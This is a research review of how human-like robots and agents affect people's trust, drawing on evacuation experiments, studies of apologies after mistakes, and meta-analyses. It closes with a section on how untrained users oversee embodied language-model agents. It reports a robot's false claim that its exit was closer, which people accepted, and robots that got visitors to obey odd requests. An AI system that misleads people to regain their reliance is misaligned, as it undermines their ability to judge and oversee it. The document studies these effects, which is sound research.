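The virtual-reality study somewhat supports the idea that a robot draws attention away from other options. Everyone whose robot shut down found somewhere safe, so the exits and hiding places cannot have been hard to find. The headset can record where people look, how much their pupils widen and how tightly they grip the controllers. Researchers could use these measurements to check whether people who followed the robot ever looked at an exit, and whether the most frightened people looked around the least.

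Stress is a weaker explanation for the corridor experiment. Participants rated its realism low, and some said they had seen and smelled the smoke but had not felt in immediate danger. People who are not afraid should not have a strong adrenaline response. Confusion may be a better explanation, since participants' confusion ratings did change noticeably.

### Authority

Deference to authority is another possible explanation. The Georgia Tech researchers suggested their robot had become an authority figure under the time pressure of the emergency. It was labeled as an emergency guide, and its lights came on when the alarm sounded. Holbrook is also studying whether people feel less responsible for their own decisions when a robot is in charge, according to UC Merced's *How I AI*.

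The label may have led participants to think, fairly reasonably, that a robot built for emergencies was good at that task even though it was bad at finding meeting rooms. Their trust would then have been specific to one function, which Lee and See call functional specificity.

Wagner notes that even seemingly trivial additions such as signs can change the results of experiments with robots. Researchers could test how much the label mattered by repeating the corridor experiment with the same robot, either with no writing on it or with a label such as "Cleaning Robot".

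Wagner recommends that designers make evacuation robots look authoritative, with flashing beacons and forceful gestures, and avoid childish designs. A commanding robot might get people moving, since they are often slow to leave. During the evacuation that followed the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center in New York, some people were still at their desks after six hours.

But a robot's authority makes people as likely to follow its wrong directions as its right ones. In one of Holbrook's studies, more than half of the participants delayed their evacuation because a robot told them to stay. Wagner therefore argues that an evacuation robot must, above all, do no harm, and that having no robot is better than having one that increases the danger.

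A robot does not need a human shape to have authority, since a label and some lights may be enough. Authority also cannot easily explain the 20-point gap in virtual reality, because both robots were guides, unless people find it more natural to take orders from something that looks like a person.

### Would people do the same in a real fire?

Participants in both main experiments were mostly or entirely students, who may trust technology more than older people do. The online samples were more varied, with an average age of about 32 in one simulated office evacuation, and were often less likely to follow the robot. But online participants were also at home watching a screen, so the difference may have nothing to do with age. Testing office workers or hotel guests in the same corridor would separate the effect of age from that of the setting.

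A more serious problem is that participants may not have believed they were in danger. Researchers cannot ethically put people at real risk, and several people in the corridor dismissed the smoke as part of the experiment. Someone who feels safe sees no risk in following a robot, so staged emergencies may exaggerate how readily people would follow one in a real fire. News of a fake emergency can also spread quickly around a university, and Wagner advises researchers to finish such experiments within a few days.

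Two findings count against the idea that people followed the robots only because they doubted the emergencies were real. In the corridor, people followed the robot whether or not they said the experiment had seemed realistic. In virtual reality, everyone sought safety when the robot shut down, which suggests that they took the emergency seriously.

The second reply is only partly convincing. A person who thinks of the scenario as a game would also run for an exit when left alone, but might follow the robot when it offers to lead, because following seems to be part of the game. The shutdown group does show that people knew what a safe response looked like, and that the robot's invitation was enough to change how they responded.

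Participants may also have been obeying the experimenters. The Georgia Tech volunteers had agreed to follow the robot to a room, and the researchers acknowledged that some may have thought they needed to keep following it to complete the experiment. Others may have followed it to be polite.

The virtual-reality design is meant to weaken this pressure by having participants explore freely beforehand. The robot also says that its software is separate from the program that chooses what happens, so participants have less reason to think it knows where the danger is. But the researchers still supply the robot and have it explain the task, so some participants may treat its requests as coming from the researchers.

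Part of the humanoid's 20-point advantage could reflect politeness rather than trust in its competence, since people may find it ruder to walk away from something with a human form. Following a robot out of politeness would be just as dangerous in a real building, but a designer who wanted to narrow the gap would have to make people comfortable refusing, as well as correct their beliefs about the robot's ability.

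Booth and colleagues (2017) avoided several of these problems by studying people who did not know they were in an experiment. They placed a robot outside a locked student residence, where it asked passers-by to let it in. The students had recently received warnings about security. Wagner, Robinette and Howard report that groups let the robot in about 70% of the time, and that individuals did so about 80% of the time when it was disguised as a food-delivery robot.

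Fifteen people recognised that the robot might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them let it in anyway. They had no experimenter to please and no reason to think anyone had ensured their safety. But this was not an emergency, and the robot was asking for help instead of giving directions. Some people may have let it in because they were helpful or curious, without trusting it.

A better test would combine a surprise alarm with an easy choice between two exits. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) describes physical experiments that do this. A smoke alarm sounds without warning while the participant is reading, and the participant can follow the robot to an unfamiliar exit or leave by the way they came in. The researchers also planned versions in which their assistants pose as other evacuees and ignore the robot's directions, to test whether people still follow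 a physical robot when they see somebody else refuse.

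## How trust changes after a human-like machine makes a mistake

In the Georgia Tech corridor experiment, people followed a robot they had just watched get lost, but that robot looked little like a person. There are arguments that a human-like robot might lose either less or more trust after a mistake.

People may lose less trust in a machine after a mistake if it seems human. They know that other people get tired and mishear things, so they may forgive a wrong answer from a talking face. If a ticket machine gave the same answer, they might decide it was broken.

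Alternatively, mistakes may damage trust more when a machine seems human. When a machine nods and makes eye contact, people may judge it by the rules of conversation. They may then see an illogical reply as rude or careless, when they would see the same reply from a plain machine as a glitch.

The same results can appear to support both predictions. Suppose passengers expect the talking face to be right 90% of the time and the website 70%. They then see ten answers from each, five of them wrong, and settle halfway between what they expected and what they saw. Their estimate falls from 90% to 70% for the face, and from 70% to 60% for the website. A researcher who measured the fall would conclude that the face made mistakes more damaging to trust, while one who measured the final level would conclude that it protected trust. Yet the passengers adjusted their estimates by the same rule for both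 displays, and only their initial expectations differed.

### Trust that lasts while advice gets worse

The best-known evidence that human-likeness helps protect trust when an adviser makes mistakes comes from three experiments in *Almost Human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016). Participants took advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. They lost trust more slowly in the more human-like advisers, an effect called trust resilience. The effect was larger when participants were more uncertain.

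The advice was getting worse, so trust should have fallen. If the ticket model became less accurate during a strike, passengers who kept believing the talking face would buy more wrong tickets than those who quickly stopped trusting the website. Resilient trust helps only when the mistake is unusual for an otherwise reliable system.

De Visser and colleagues also gave their advisers human-like ways of repairing trust, which largely removed the differences between the advisers. A machine's behaviour after a mistake may therefore affect trust more than its appearance does.

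*Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents* (Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl, 2024), a later replication, did not find that human-likeness reduced the loss of trust after mistakes. In the study, 60 people guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words with advice from a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer. The advice went from always right to always wrong in four stages. Trust declined differently across the advisers, but there was little evidence that it was resilient for any of them. Each participant used all four, so seeing one adviser get worse may have made people wary of the next.

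A machine's role may also affect how readily people forgive it. In *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less*, Gall and Stanton (2024) gave 31 people artificial teammates of different military ranks in an air-traffic control game. As the title indicates, the junior human-like teammates benefited. People may expect less of a subordinate and so be less disappointed when it makes a mistake.

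### A robot that apologised for dropping an egg

*Believing in BERT* (Hamacher et al., 2016) tested what happens when a robot shows emotion about its own mistake. Twenty-one people made a pretend omelette with three versions of a humanoid robot that handed them polystyrene eggs. One silent version made no mistakes, and another silent version dropped an egg. The third also dropped an egg, but it could talk, and it apologised with an exaggerated look of sadness.

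| Version of the robot | Average trust (out of 5) | People who would give it the job |
|---|---|---|
| Silent, no mistake | 2.57 | 6 |
| Silent, dropped an egg | 2.00 | 0 |
| Talking and apologetic, dropped an egg | 2.66 | 15 |

The emotional robot scored 2.66 and the one that made no mistake scored 2.57, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both scored significantly higher than the silent robot that dropped an egg, so the talking and the apology together roughly made up for the mistake. Holbrook and colleagues overstate this result in their drone paper, where they cite the experiment as showing that people trusted the emotional robot more than the one that made no mistake.

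The experiment cannot separate the effect of the apology from the effect of the robot's other speech, because the third robot also asked whether people were ready for each egg. One participant said the silent versions made them nervous about when to hold out a hand. Both clumsy robots tried again with a different way of handing over the egg, so the second attempt does not explain the difference between them.

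An apology can also look like evidence of ability, because a robot that apologises for dropping an egg seems to be monitoring its own work. Hamacher and colleagues suggest that some participants credited the robot with more intelligence for this reason. But the researchers had programmed it to drop the egg and apologise, so the apology was not evidence that it could detect other mistakes.

Some participants were reluctant to hurt the robot's feelings. At the end, the talking robot asked whether it had got the job. One woman said yes but then chose the silent, error-free version on the questionnaire. Another participant wrote "emotional blackmail" on a notepad.

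Mistakes can even make a robot more likeable. The World Economic Forum's *We find faulty robots more likeable. This is why* (2017) describes an experiment in which people noticed a robot's mistakes but liked it more than a flawless one, and did not rate it as significantly less intelligent. However, liking a clumsy robot does not mean relying on it, and a mistake such as dropping a polystyrene egg does no harm.

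### Mistakes that seem like bad manners

*Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior* (Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of the opposite prediction. Fifty men each spent about two and a half hours with Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot that a hidden operator controlled from a script. For half of the men, Pepper made eye contact, gestured, nodded and murmured "uh-huh" as it listened. For the others, it said the same things but stayed still and gave none of these signals.

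In Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, each man had three sessions with the robot Pepper. Each session began with four minutes of small talk about subjects such as travel or superpowers. He then imagined being stranded on a desert island and chose the most useful of three items, after which Pepper argued for a different one. He also ranked five paintings, heard Pepper's opinion and could change his ranking.

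Pepper behaved well in the first two sessions. In the third, it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks, asked the man to repeat himself and gave illogical reasons for its choices.

The researchers measured trust with questionnaires and filmed the sessions to count how often the men changed a decision to match Pepper's suggestion. A sensor on the forehead tracked oxygen in the front of the brain, which indicates how active it is. The researchers also used saliva samples to measure oxytocin, a hormone people usually associate with bonding. The table shows what happened when Pepper began making mistakes.

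| Measure | Expressive Pepper | Still Pepper |
|---|---|---|
| Stated trust | Fell | Fell |
| Influence on decisions | Fell | Fell |
| Activity in brain regions linked to social reasoning | Rose | No such rise |
| Oxytocin | Rose, and higher levels went with lower trust | Rose, without a reliable link to trust |
| Link between a man's trust and whether he took the advice | Yes | No reliable link |

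Pepper's influence score fell from 0.25 to 0.10 after it made obvious mistakes, according to Humanoid.guide's *Pepper robot trust study finds social gestures can backfire*. Its gestures did not prevent the drop, which suggests that human-like behavior does not strongly protect trust in a robot, at least when its mistakes are this obvious.

It is less clear whether the gestures increased the loss of trust. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports that trust fell faster and further for the expressive robot. But in *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up*, an article about their own experiment, Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) write that errors damaged people's trust in the robot and its influence on them whether or not it was expressive. They say the gestures changed how people's brains handled the mistakes, which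 is a more modest claim than the article's title suggests.

The researchers interpret the brain activity as a sign that the men saw the expressive robot's mistakes as social violations. In their account, the two brain regions worked together more closely, oxytocin rose, trust fell, and the men then took less of Pepper's advice. They suggest that oxytocin acted as a warning signal rather than a sign of affection.

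This chain of events is the weakest part of the evidence, because it rests on correlations from exploratory analyses of about 25 men. A rise in activity in these brain regions also does not prove that someone feels wronged, since the regions become active for other reasons. In *Multimodal neurocognitive and neurohormonal assessment of human behavior during naturalistic human-robot interactions*, Topoglu (2026) found more activity in the front of the brain when people solved mental tasks with a robot that worked properly.

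The mistakes also came in the last session, when the men may have been tired. Topoglu and colleagues ran checks with the order varied, and the results went in the same direction but supported the pattern only weakly. All the participants were young men and met only one type of robot.

Even if expressive robots do lose more trust, their users may not be worse off. When Pepper's reasons stopped making sense, the men were right to take less of its advice. The loss of trust would be harmful if people also stopped believing a robot's good advice because it had once interrupted them.

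### Obeying a faulty robot

Mistakes by the humanoid robot Pepper made people less willing to do what it suggested. But in *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) found that people kept obeying a robot after they had stopped trusting it.

Forty people aged 19 to 60 came one at a time to a real house in England, supposedly to have lunch with a friend. The friend was out, but the friend's robot was there. For some visitors, the robot moved smoothly and did what they selected. For the others, it carried out the wrong instruction and sometimes drove in the wrong direction.

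The robot then made four odd requests. It asked the visitor to throw away a pile of unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, pick up the friend's laptop to look up a recipe, and log in with a password the robot supplied.

Visitors rated the faulty robot as significantly less trustworthy, but they were about as likely to do what it asked as visitors with the working robot. Across both groups, 27 of 40 poured the juice. Compliance varied significantly with whether the visitor could undo the action, but not with the robot's performance. With about 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of the faults.

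*Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015) groups the explanations that the visitors gave afterwards. Twenty-six of the 40 said they had simply followed instructions, which the researchers call "autopilot mode". Eight mentioned that they were in an experiment or would not normally have done it, and six expressed regret. Some saw the robot as an extension of the researchers.

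Some of this obedience may have been reasonable. Driving badly is poor evidence that a robot has misunderstood its owner's wishes, and a visitor might assume that the owner wanted the letters thrown away. But the faulty robot had also carried out the wrong instruction, which gave visitors a reason to doubt its requests, and it is less plausible that the owner wanted orange juice poured into a plant.

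Every visitor met the same kind of robot, so the experiment does not show whether a more human-like robot would have increased or reduced obedience. It does show that people are not necessarily safer when they say they trust a robot less. For example, train passengers might rate a station's robot poorly after several mistakes but still board the trains it recommends.

### Apologies and promises

An apology is a human-like response to a mistake, and a machine can make one without a human face or body. In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner tested apologies from a simulated wheeled robot that had pointing arms and communicated through speech bubbles. They analysed the choices of 319 online participants.

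The robot led each person through a virtual office to a meeting room, either directly or by a roundabout route. A fire alarm then sounded, and people had 30 seconds to get out. They could follow the robot to an unmarked exit, follow the signs to another exit about as far away, or go back the way they had come.

When the robot had taken the direct route and gave no message, 71% of people followed it in the emergency. After the roundabout route, only 24% did. The researchers then tested whether messages could restore people's trust after the roundabout route.

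| Message | On reaching the meeting room | During the emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Apology for taking so long | No significant effect | More people followed |
| Promise to be a better guide | No significant effect | More people followed |
| "This exit is closer" | Not tested | More people followed |
| Empty speech bubble | Not tested | No significant effect |

After the messages that worked, people followed the robot about as often as they followed the one that had made no mistake. The empty bubble had no significant effect, so the successful messages probably did more than draw attention to the robot.

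The promise worked significantly better during the emergency than before it. The apology's effect did not differ significantly between the two times, so it is less certain that an early apology is useless. Each group had only about 25 to 35 people.

The researchers excluded anyone who could not identify what the robot had said, so the remaining participants had not forgotten the early messages. The researchers suggest that a promise about "next time" seems empty when there may be no next time, whereas a promise about "this time" is concrete. Another possible explanation is that, after reaching the meeting room, people had to say whether the robot had guided them well. An early apology came before they committed to that judgement, while a later one may have given them a new reason to set it aside.

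In the egg experiment, the robot apologised straight away and kept people's trust, which seems to conflict with this finding. But people saw that robot hand over another egg successfully before they rated it, whereas the early apology in the virtual office was followed by no evidence of improvement. The egg experiment also measured what people said, while the office experiment measured what they did.

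None of the successful messages made the robot a better guide. The claim that its exit was closer was false, since both exits were about the same distance away, but people accepted it without checking. An apology is useful if the system has corrected the fault. Otherwise it leads people to rely again on a machine that is no more accurate than before.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement may come from the kind of mistake. Pepper gave reasons for its advice that people could hear made no sense, and they took less of that advice. The home robot drove badly and carried out the wrong instruction before it made its odd requests, and people still did what it asked. Reliance may fall most when the mistake is in the advice that people are deciding whether to take.

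People also have to notice a mistake before it can reduce their trust. Anyone can tell when a robot interrupts, but a passenger may not discover that an answer about a fare was wrong until an inspector checks their ticket. The drone operators never discovered which of the robot's answers were wrong. A polite robot that gives wrong answers could therefore keep more trust than a rude one that gives right answers. An expressive robot could help if it apologized only for real errors, because people would then learn of mistakes they had missed.

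Expectations also matter. Three people in the egg experiment had believed before it began that the robot could juggle, and two of them were very dissatisfied with all three versions, including the one that made no mistakes. Two people are too few to prove much, but their reaction fits the idea that a human-like body reduces trust by leading people to expect too much.

If so, the effect of appearance should fade as people get to know a machine. Carter, Loft and Visser (2023) predict this in *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*. They also predict that trust is more fragile when people cannot foresee the errors. They gave 98 students a system that identified ships through a simulated periscope. The system was always right in clear weather, right half the time in haze and always wrong in fog.

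The system appeared to some students as a humanoid robot and to others as a camera lens. The humanoid seemed more human-like, but there was no evidence that it affected stated trust, calibration or students' confidence in the advice they accepted. A tone of voice that signalled doubt about a particular answer improved all three. Over 96 ships, the students had many more chances to learn when the system failed than people who use a machine only once.

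The order of good and bad experiences may matter too. In Topoglu's dissertation, people worked with a robot on four consecutive days, and those who began with a faulty robot reported more rapport when they switched to a reliable one. People would own a home robot for much longer than four days. Salem and colleagues ask what would happen if a robot worked correctly for two years and then made one serious mistake. No experiment described here lasted long enough to answer that.

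## How large the effect is across many studies

Experiments on how human likeness affects trust have had conflicting results, and many had too few participants to detect a small effect. A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into an average, usually giving more weight to larger studies. Because studies measure trust on different scales, meta-analysts first convert every result to a common unit.

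One such unit is the standardised difference, the gap between two average ratings divided by the typical spread of individual ratings. In the peer-support comparison, average trust was 0.45 points lower for the virtual human than for voice alone, and the spread was about 1.6 points, so the standardised difference was about −0.28. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of the voice would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the virtual human about 58 times in 100, compared with 50 times in 100 if there were no difference.

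Researchers usually call a standardised difference of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Many meta-analyses report a correlation instead, for which 0.1 is small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large.

### Human-like machines compared with plainer ones

In 2021, Roesler and colleagues combined 187 results from 78 studies of robots, with about 6,000 participants. According to *Talking body*, a study of human-like bodies and voices, they found that human likeness had a medium positive effect both on people's overall responses to robots and on trust.

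Xu, Chen and You (2023), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to a Credible and Socially Present Robot*, found a smaller effect. They combined 44 results on trust from 4,147 people and separately analyzed the features that researchers had varied. Their definition of a social robot included chatbots and voice assistants.

The table shows the correlation between each feature and trust. The last column converts each correlation into how often a person who met the more human-like version would trust it more than a person who met the plainer version would trust that one.

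| Feature | Results combined | Correlation with trust | Times in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 13 | 0.10 to 0.12 | 56 to 57 |
| Voice | 8 | 0.13 | 57 |
| Facial cues | 6 | 0.17 to 0.28 | 60 to 66 |
| Movement | 8 | 0.20 to 0.31 | 62 to 68 |
| Language | 7 | 0.22 | 63 |
| *All features* | *44* | *0.14 to 0.17* | *58 to 60* |

Some papers reported a result only as "not significant", without a figure. Counting those results as zero gives the lower numbers, and leaving them out gives the higher ones.

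Appearance had the weakest link with trust, and its margin of error includes zero. Xu and colleagues suggest several reasons, including the uncanny valley and the machine heuristic, the idea that people may assume a machine-like object is objective and reliable. A plain ticket machine, for example, could gain some trust because it looks like a machine.

In their summary, the researchers describe the effects of facial and movement cues as medium to large. That description fits their separate results on social presence, the feeling of being with another social being, better than their results on trust. But even for social presence, the large figure for facial cues (0.69) comes from a single experiment with 24 people.

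The categories also don't quite match the choices a railway company would face. The facial cues were mostly behaviours, such as smiling or looking at the person, so they don't show the effect of adding a face to a text display. Only two of the eight voice comparisons were between a voice and text, with correlations of about 0.13 and 0.02. Most of the others compared a human voice with a synthetic one.

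One of the language results compared a robot that made errors with one that did not. People had good reason to trust the error-free robot more, so the figure for language partly reflects the robots' performance.

### When the link is stronger

In *The Impact of Anthropomorphism in Artificial Intelligence Agents on Human-Agent Trust*, Zhou, Zhao and Zhao (2025) combined 62 studies with 18,878 people and found a moderate positive correlation between human-like features and trust. The correlations for movement, personality and voice were also moderate.

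The link was stronger for agents without a physical body than for robots, and when people interacted with the agent remotely. Xu and colleagues instead found that human-like cues affected trust more when the robot was in the room. The first meta-analysis therefore suggests that a human-like design would matter more on the station screen, while Xu and colleagues' suggests it would matter more in the hall.

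Both findings come from comparing studies that also differed in their tasks, participants and designs, so neither shows what would happen if a company moved the same character from a screen into a robot.

Zhou, Zhao and Zhao found a stronger link between human-likeness and trust when the agent acted as a servant than as a collaborator. In workplaces, a human-like voice was more strongly linked to trust, while appearance and personality had stronger links elsewhere.

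Human likeness also seems to affect some people more than others. Xu and colleagues found smaller effects among university students. If the same is true in emergencies, the evacuation experiments, which relied heavily on students, may understate how much a humanoid body would affect the public. *Bridging the trust gap*, a meta-analysis of chatbot adoption, reports that the link between anthropomorphism and trust is stronger in Eastern cultures than in Western ones, and weaker in more individualistic cultures.

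### Children's trust in robots

Research on children separates two kinds of trust that many adult studies combine. Competency trust is the belief that a robot is capable or reliable, while social trust is the belief that it will keep its word, for example by keeping a secret.

*A Meta-analysis on Children's Trust in Social Robots* (Stower, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues, 2021) combined 20 studies and analysed social trust and trust in competence separately, then together. Positive numbers mean more trust in the more human-like option.

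| Kind of trust | Analysed separately | Analysed together |
|---|---|---|
| Competency trust | +0.17, not significant | −0.26, significant |
| Social trust | +0.18, not significant | +0.18, not significant |

The estimated effect of a robot's human likeness on children's trust in its competence changed direction depending on the statistical model, so it is weak evidence of an effect either way. Stower and colleagues call the negative effect tentative. They suggest that human-like robots may raise children's expectations and then disappoint them, or that children may associate machine-like robots with intelligence.

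It is also unclear what "more human-like" meant in these results. The researchers counted robots that made mistakes as more human-like because earlier studies had found that people saw them that way. They also included comparisons between a robot and a real person, counting the person as more human-like. A negative result could therefore mean that children trusted a robot more than an adult, which is little help in deciding whether to give a robot a face.

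The studies were also small. Those that compared separate groups of children on competency trust averaged about 40 participants, which gave them an 11% chance of detecting an effect of the size found in the separate analysis. They would have needed 558 children in each group for an 80% chance.

### Machines compared with people

*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 162 studies in which people dealt with either an artificial partner or a human one, and found that the two performed equally well.

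People judged the artificial partners less competent than the human ones, with a standardised difference of −0.46. If one person rated a human partner and another rated a machine, the human would get the higher rating about 63 times in 100. The partners performed the same, so this gap reflects what people believed about machines or how the machines looked and sounded.

By contrast, the difference in trust was not statistically significant for either stated trust (−0.11) or trusting behaviour (−0.02). The evidence for equal trust was strong for behaviour, but stated trust may still differ modestly. People may therefore rate a machine as less competent than a person and still rely on it just as much.

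The competence gap between human and artificial partners was −0.61 when they looked different, but shrank to −0.17 and was no longer statistically significant when they looked the same. The smaller gap isn't clear evidence that a human face makes a machine seem more competent, because two partners also look the same when both communicate through a text window and neither shows a face.

Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2026) found a similar split between customers' opinions and behaviour in *Automated Versus Human Agents*, which combined 943 results from 327 studies comparing human staff with robots, chatbots and algorithms. Customers saw the machines as slightly less competent (a correlation of −0.14) and were less positive about them on measures such as trust and rapport (−0.19). Yet they were about as likely to choose and buy from the machines as the human staff.

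This reassuring result about behaviour is based on limited evidence. Only about a tenth of the results were measures of behaviour, and in about 70% of the studies people imagined a situation instead of experiencing it. A customer who buys from a chatbot may also have checked its advice first, so the purchase doesn't necessarily show that they trusted the advice.

Gelbrich and colleagues had independent raters score, on a nine-point scale, how human each machine looked. Robots had an average disadvantage of 0.17 against human staff, and each extra point of human likeness narrowed it by about 0.03. For chatbots the average disadvantage was 0.12, and each extra point widened it by about 0.045. Giving the machine a name helped both robots and chatbots.

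The result for chatbots seems to conflict with Zhou, Zhao and Zhao's finding that appearance was more strongly linked to trust for agents without a physical body. But Gelbrich and colleagues combined trust with many other responses, including satisfaction and purchases, so both findings could hold if a human-like face raises trust in a chatbot but makes customers less satisfied with it.

Machines were also at less of a disadvantage against human staff when a customer was refused a loan or received poor service. The researchers suggest that people take a refusal less personally when it comes from a machine. This forgiveness differs from the kind de Visser and colleagues studied, because here the machine benefits from seeming less human.

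People may be getting used to machines in these roles. In *From Tools to Agents*, Li, Lai and Wang (2025) combined 287 results from more than 119,000 people and found a small, decreasing reluctance to accept AI in place of humans. Gelbrich and colleagues also found that the gap narrowed over time for chatbots and algorithms, but not for robots.

### Why the two sets of findings are compatible

People can prefer a human to a humanoid robot, and a humanoid robot to a plain machine. Suppose passengers rate a ticket clerk's competence at 5.5 out of 7, a humanoid robot's at 5.0 and a plain ticket machine's at 4.7, although all three give equally good answers. A researcher who compares the clerk with the humanoid will find that people consider machines less competent than humans, while one who compares the humanoid with the ticket machine will find that human likeness makes a machine seem more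 competent.

Passengers can also overtrust a robot that they think is less competent than a clerk. For example, they might expect the clerk to be right 95% of the time and the robot 90%, when the robot is right only 80% of the time.

These invented ratings show only that both findings can be true. The real order may vary with the task, and perceived competence may not depend on how human a system seems. Miederer and colleagues' results suggest this, but their meta-analysis built on Gelbrich and colleagues' data, so the two do not independently confirm each other.

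### What the averages leave out

Most of this evidence is self-reported. Xu and colleagues excluded five papers for measuring behaviour, such as how people divided resources. The comparisons with human partners include more behavioural measures, but they cannot show how giving a machine a face affects trust.

Few of the studies included wrong advice from the AI, so the averages cannot show whether human likeness makes people better or worse at telling right advice from wrong.

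An average can also hide large differences between situations. Using a standard conversion, the humanoid's advantage over the less human-like robot in the virtual-reality evacuation is a standardised difference of about 0.46, while the difference between the humanoid and the talking machine in the drone experiment is about −0.03. Xu and colleagues' estimate for appearance is 0.21 to 0.24 in the same unit, which is a reasonable summary of many studies but a poor prediction for either experiment. Both experiments also measured reliance, not stated trust.

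Another problem is that some meta-analyses combine experiments with surveys, in which people who like technology may rate a machine as both more human-like and more trustworthy. In *Understanding anthropomorphism in service provision* (2021), Blut, Wang and colleagues combined data from 11,053 people and found that perceived intelligence and usefulness helped explain the link between seeing a service robot as human-like and intending to use it. This fits the idea that people take human likeness as a sign of ability, but they may also see a robot as more human-like because it seems intelligent.

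*Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* reviews five studies of anthropomorphism, in which experiments and a survey gave different results. The four experiments had mixed results, and several found no effect on trust or an effect only under certain conditions. For example, human-like explanations did not increase trust. The survey, of people who already used a voice assistant, found that those who saw it as more human-like also trusted its integrity more.

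Many of the machines in these studies are also out of date. Xu and colleagues' search ended in May 2020, and Stower and colleagues' in January 2020. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues searched until February 2024, but no study of generative AI met their criteria. Most of the artificial partners they covered followed fixed rules, used older forms of machine learning or had a hidden human operator.

Today's language models can converse fluently in text alone. A face may add less to such a system than it did to a robot with a few scripted lines, because the text already seems human. It could also add more if fluent answers make the face more convincing.

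## Oversight of language-model agents with a face or body by untrained users

Suppose the railway company now lets its robot, which so far has only answered questions, change bookings and carry luggage. The robot becomes a language-model agent, a system in which a large language model chooses and carries out actions. A passenger asks it to move her to a later train and take her suitcase to platform 4. She has to oversee it, which means noticing its errors and correcting or stopping it while it works. She is an untrained user, because nobody has taught her how it fails.

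No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have directly tested whether giving a language-model agent a face or body makes untrained users worse at catching its errors. Researchers would have to vary how human the agent looks, keep its errors the same, and count how many users catch. Instead, they have studied people talking to language-model robots and people supervising robots that do not look human.

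### Talking to language-model robots

Hriscu, Sanfeliu and Garrell (2025), in *AI or Human?*, tested whether people can tell if a language model or a person is controlling a robot. Thirty-four people asked a two-armed robot about a university building and handed it a package. A language model wrote the robot's replies and triggered its movements for half of them, and a hidden person did so for the rest. The robot used the same synthetic voice in both cases. Participants identified the operator correctly in 71 of 136 interactions (52%), about as often as they would have by guessing.

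Participants usually said that AI was in control, whether it was a language model or a human operator. They recognised the language model in 53 of its 68 interactions, but mistook the human operator for AI in 50 of 68. In eight interactions, the model answered a question that its reference document did not cover, when it should have said that it didn't know. Participants identified it as AI in six of those eight (75%), compared with 78% of its interactions overall, so the unsupported answers do not seem to have helped them recognise it.

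*Botson* (Abu-raddaha, Bellaire and colleagues, 2026) compared a small humanoid with a voice-only assistant that used the same model, GPT-4o. Six people used both to solve a crossword. They rated the voice-only assistant as more helpful (4.33 out of 5, compared with 2.83 for the humanoid), but on average trusted the two equally to give correct answers. The sample is too small to support firm conclusions, and the humanoid also had a more robotic voice and a button that people had to press before speaking.

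A language model can be persuasive without a body. According to *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), conversations with a language model changed people's answers substantially more than fixed hints or conversations with human advisers did. Some of a talking robot's influence may therefore come from its language model rather than its body.

### Humanoids in homes and workplaces

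Companies are shipping many more humanoid robots than a year ago. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300% YoY in H1 2026* (2026) puts the total for the first half of 2026 at over 22,000. TechNode (2026) gives about 19,100, up from roughly 5,100 in the same period of 2025.

Counterpoint Research estimates that over 60% of the robots went to entertainment, performance, research and producing training data, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehousing. TechNode reports that over 70% went to industrial and commercial uses, a category that may include paid performances. On either count, most went to organisations rather than households.

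NEO is 1X's humanoid robot for homes. In *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*, Merritt (2026) gives its price as $20,000, or $499 a month with a six-month commitment. According to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*, 1X has started full production in California and plans to deliver the first robots to private customers by the end of 2026.

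People still do some of the work of 1X's NEO robot remotely. DroneXL (2025) reported that every task in the Wall Street Journal's tests needed a remote human operator. Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) still described a robot controlled by an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset. OODA Loop reports that owners can schedule help from a 1X expert for tasks NEO cannot yet do alone, and that 1X has not specified which functions will work without help at launch.

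Remote operators make it harder for owners to judge the robot's own ability. Suppose an operator completes 95 chores in 100, while the software alone completes 65. An owner who has watched the operator's work may reasonably expect 95% and stop paying attention just as the software takes over. Her trust would lack what Lee and See call temporal specificity, because it would not change when the robot's ability did. Hriscu and colleagues' results suggest that she might not notice the switch from the robot's speech, although an operator may be easier to recognise by movement than by speech.

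### Where oversight can fail

To stop a mistake, a passenger has to watch what a robot does, notice that something is wrong, judge that it matters, and intervene in time. The robot's human likeness could help or hurt at each step.

| Step | How human likeness could help | How it could hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Watching | A moving figure in the room is hard to ignore | Eye contact and small talk distract from the work |
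| Noticing an error | Gaze and reach show what the robot is about to do | People look less hard if they expect the robot to be right |
| Judging it serious | People can easily picture the harm a strong body could do | People excuse the error as they would a colleague's |
| Intervening | People already know how to tell someone to stop | Interrupting feels rude |

Most of these are predictions. The evidence comes largely from machines with few human-like features.

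A body shows only part of what an agent does. A passenger can see a robot carry her suitcase, but she can't see it change her booking in software. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) lists limited visibility among the ways human–agent interaction fails, because users cannot tell what an agent is doing, has done or plans to do next. If the robot's movements hold the passenger's attention, she may be less likely to check the booking on her phone.

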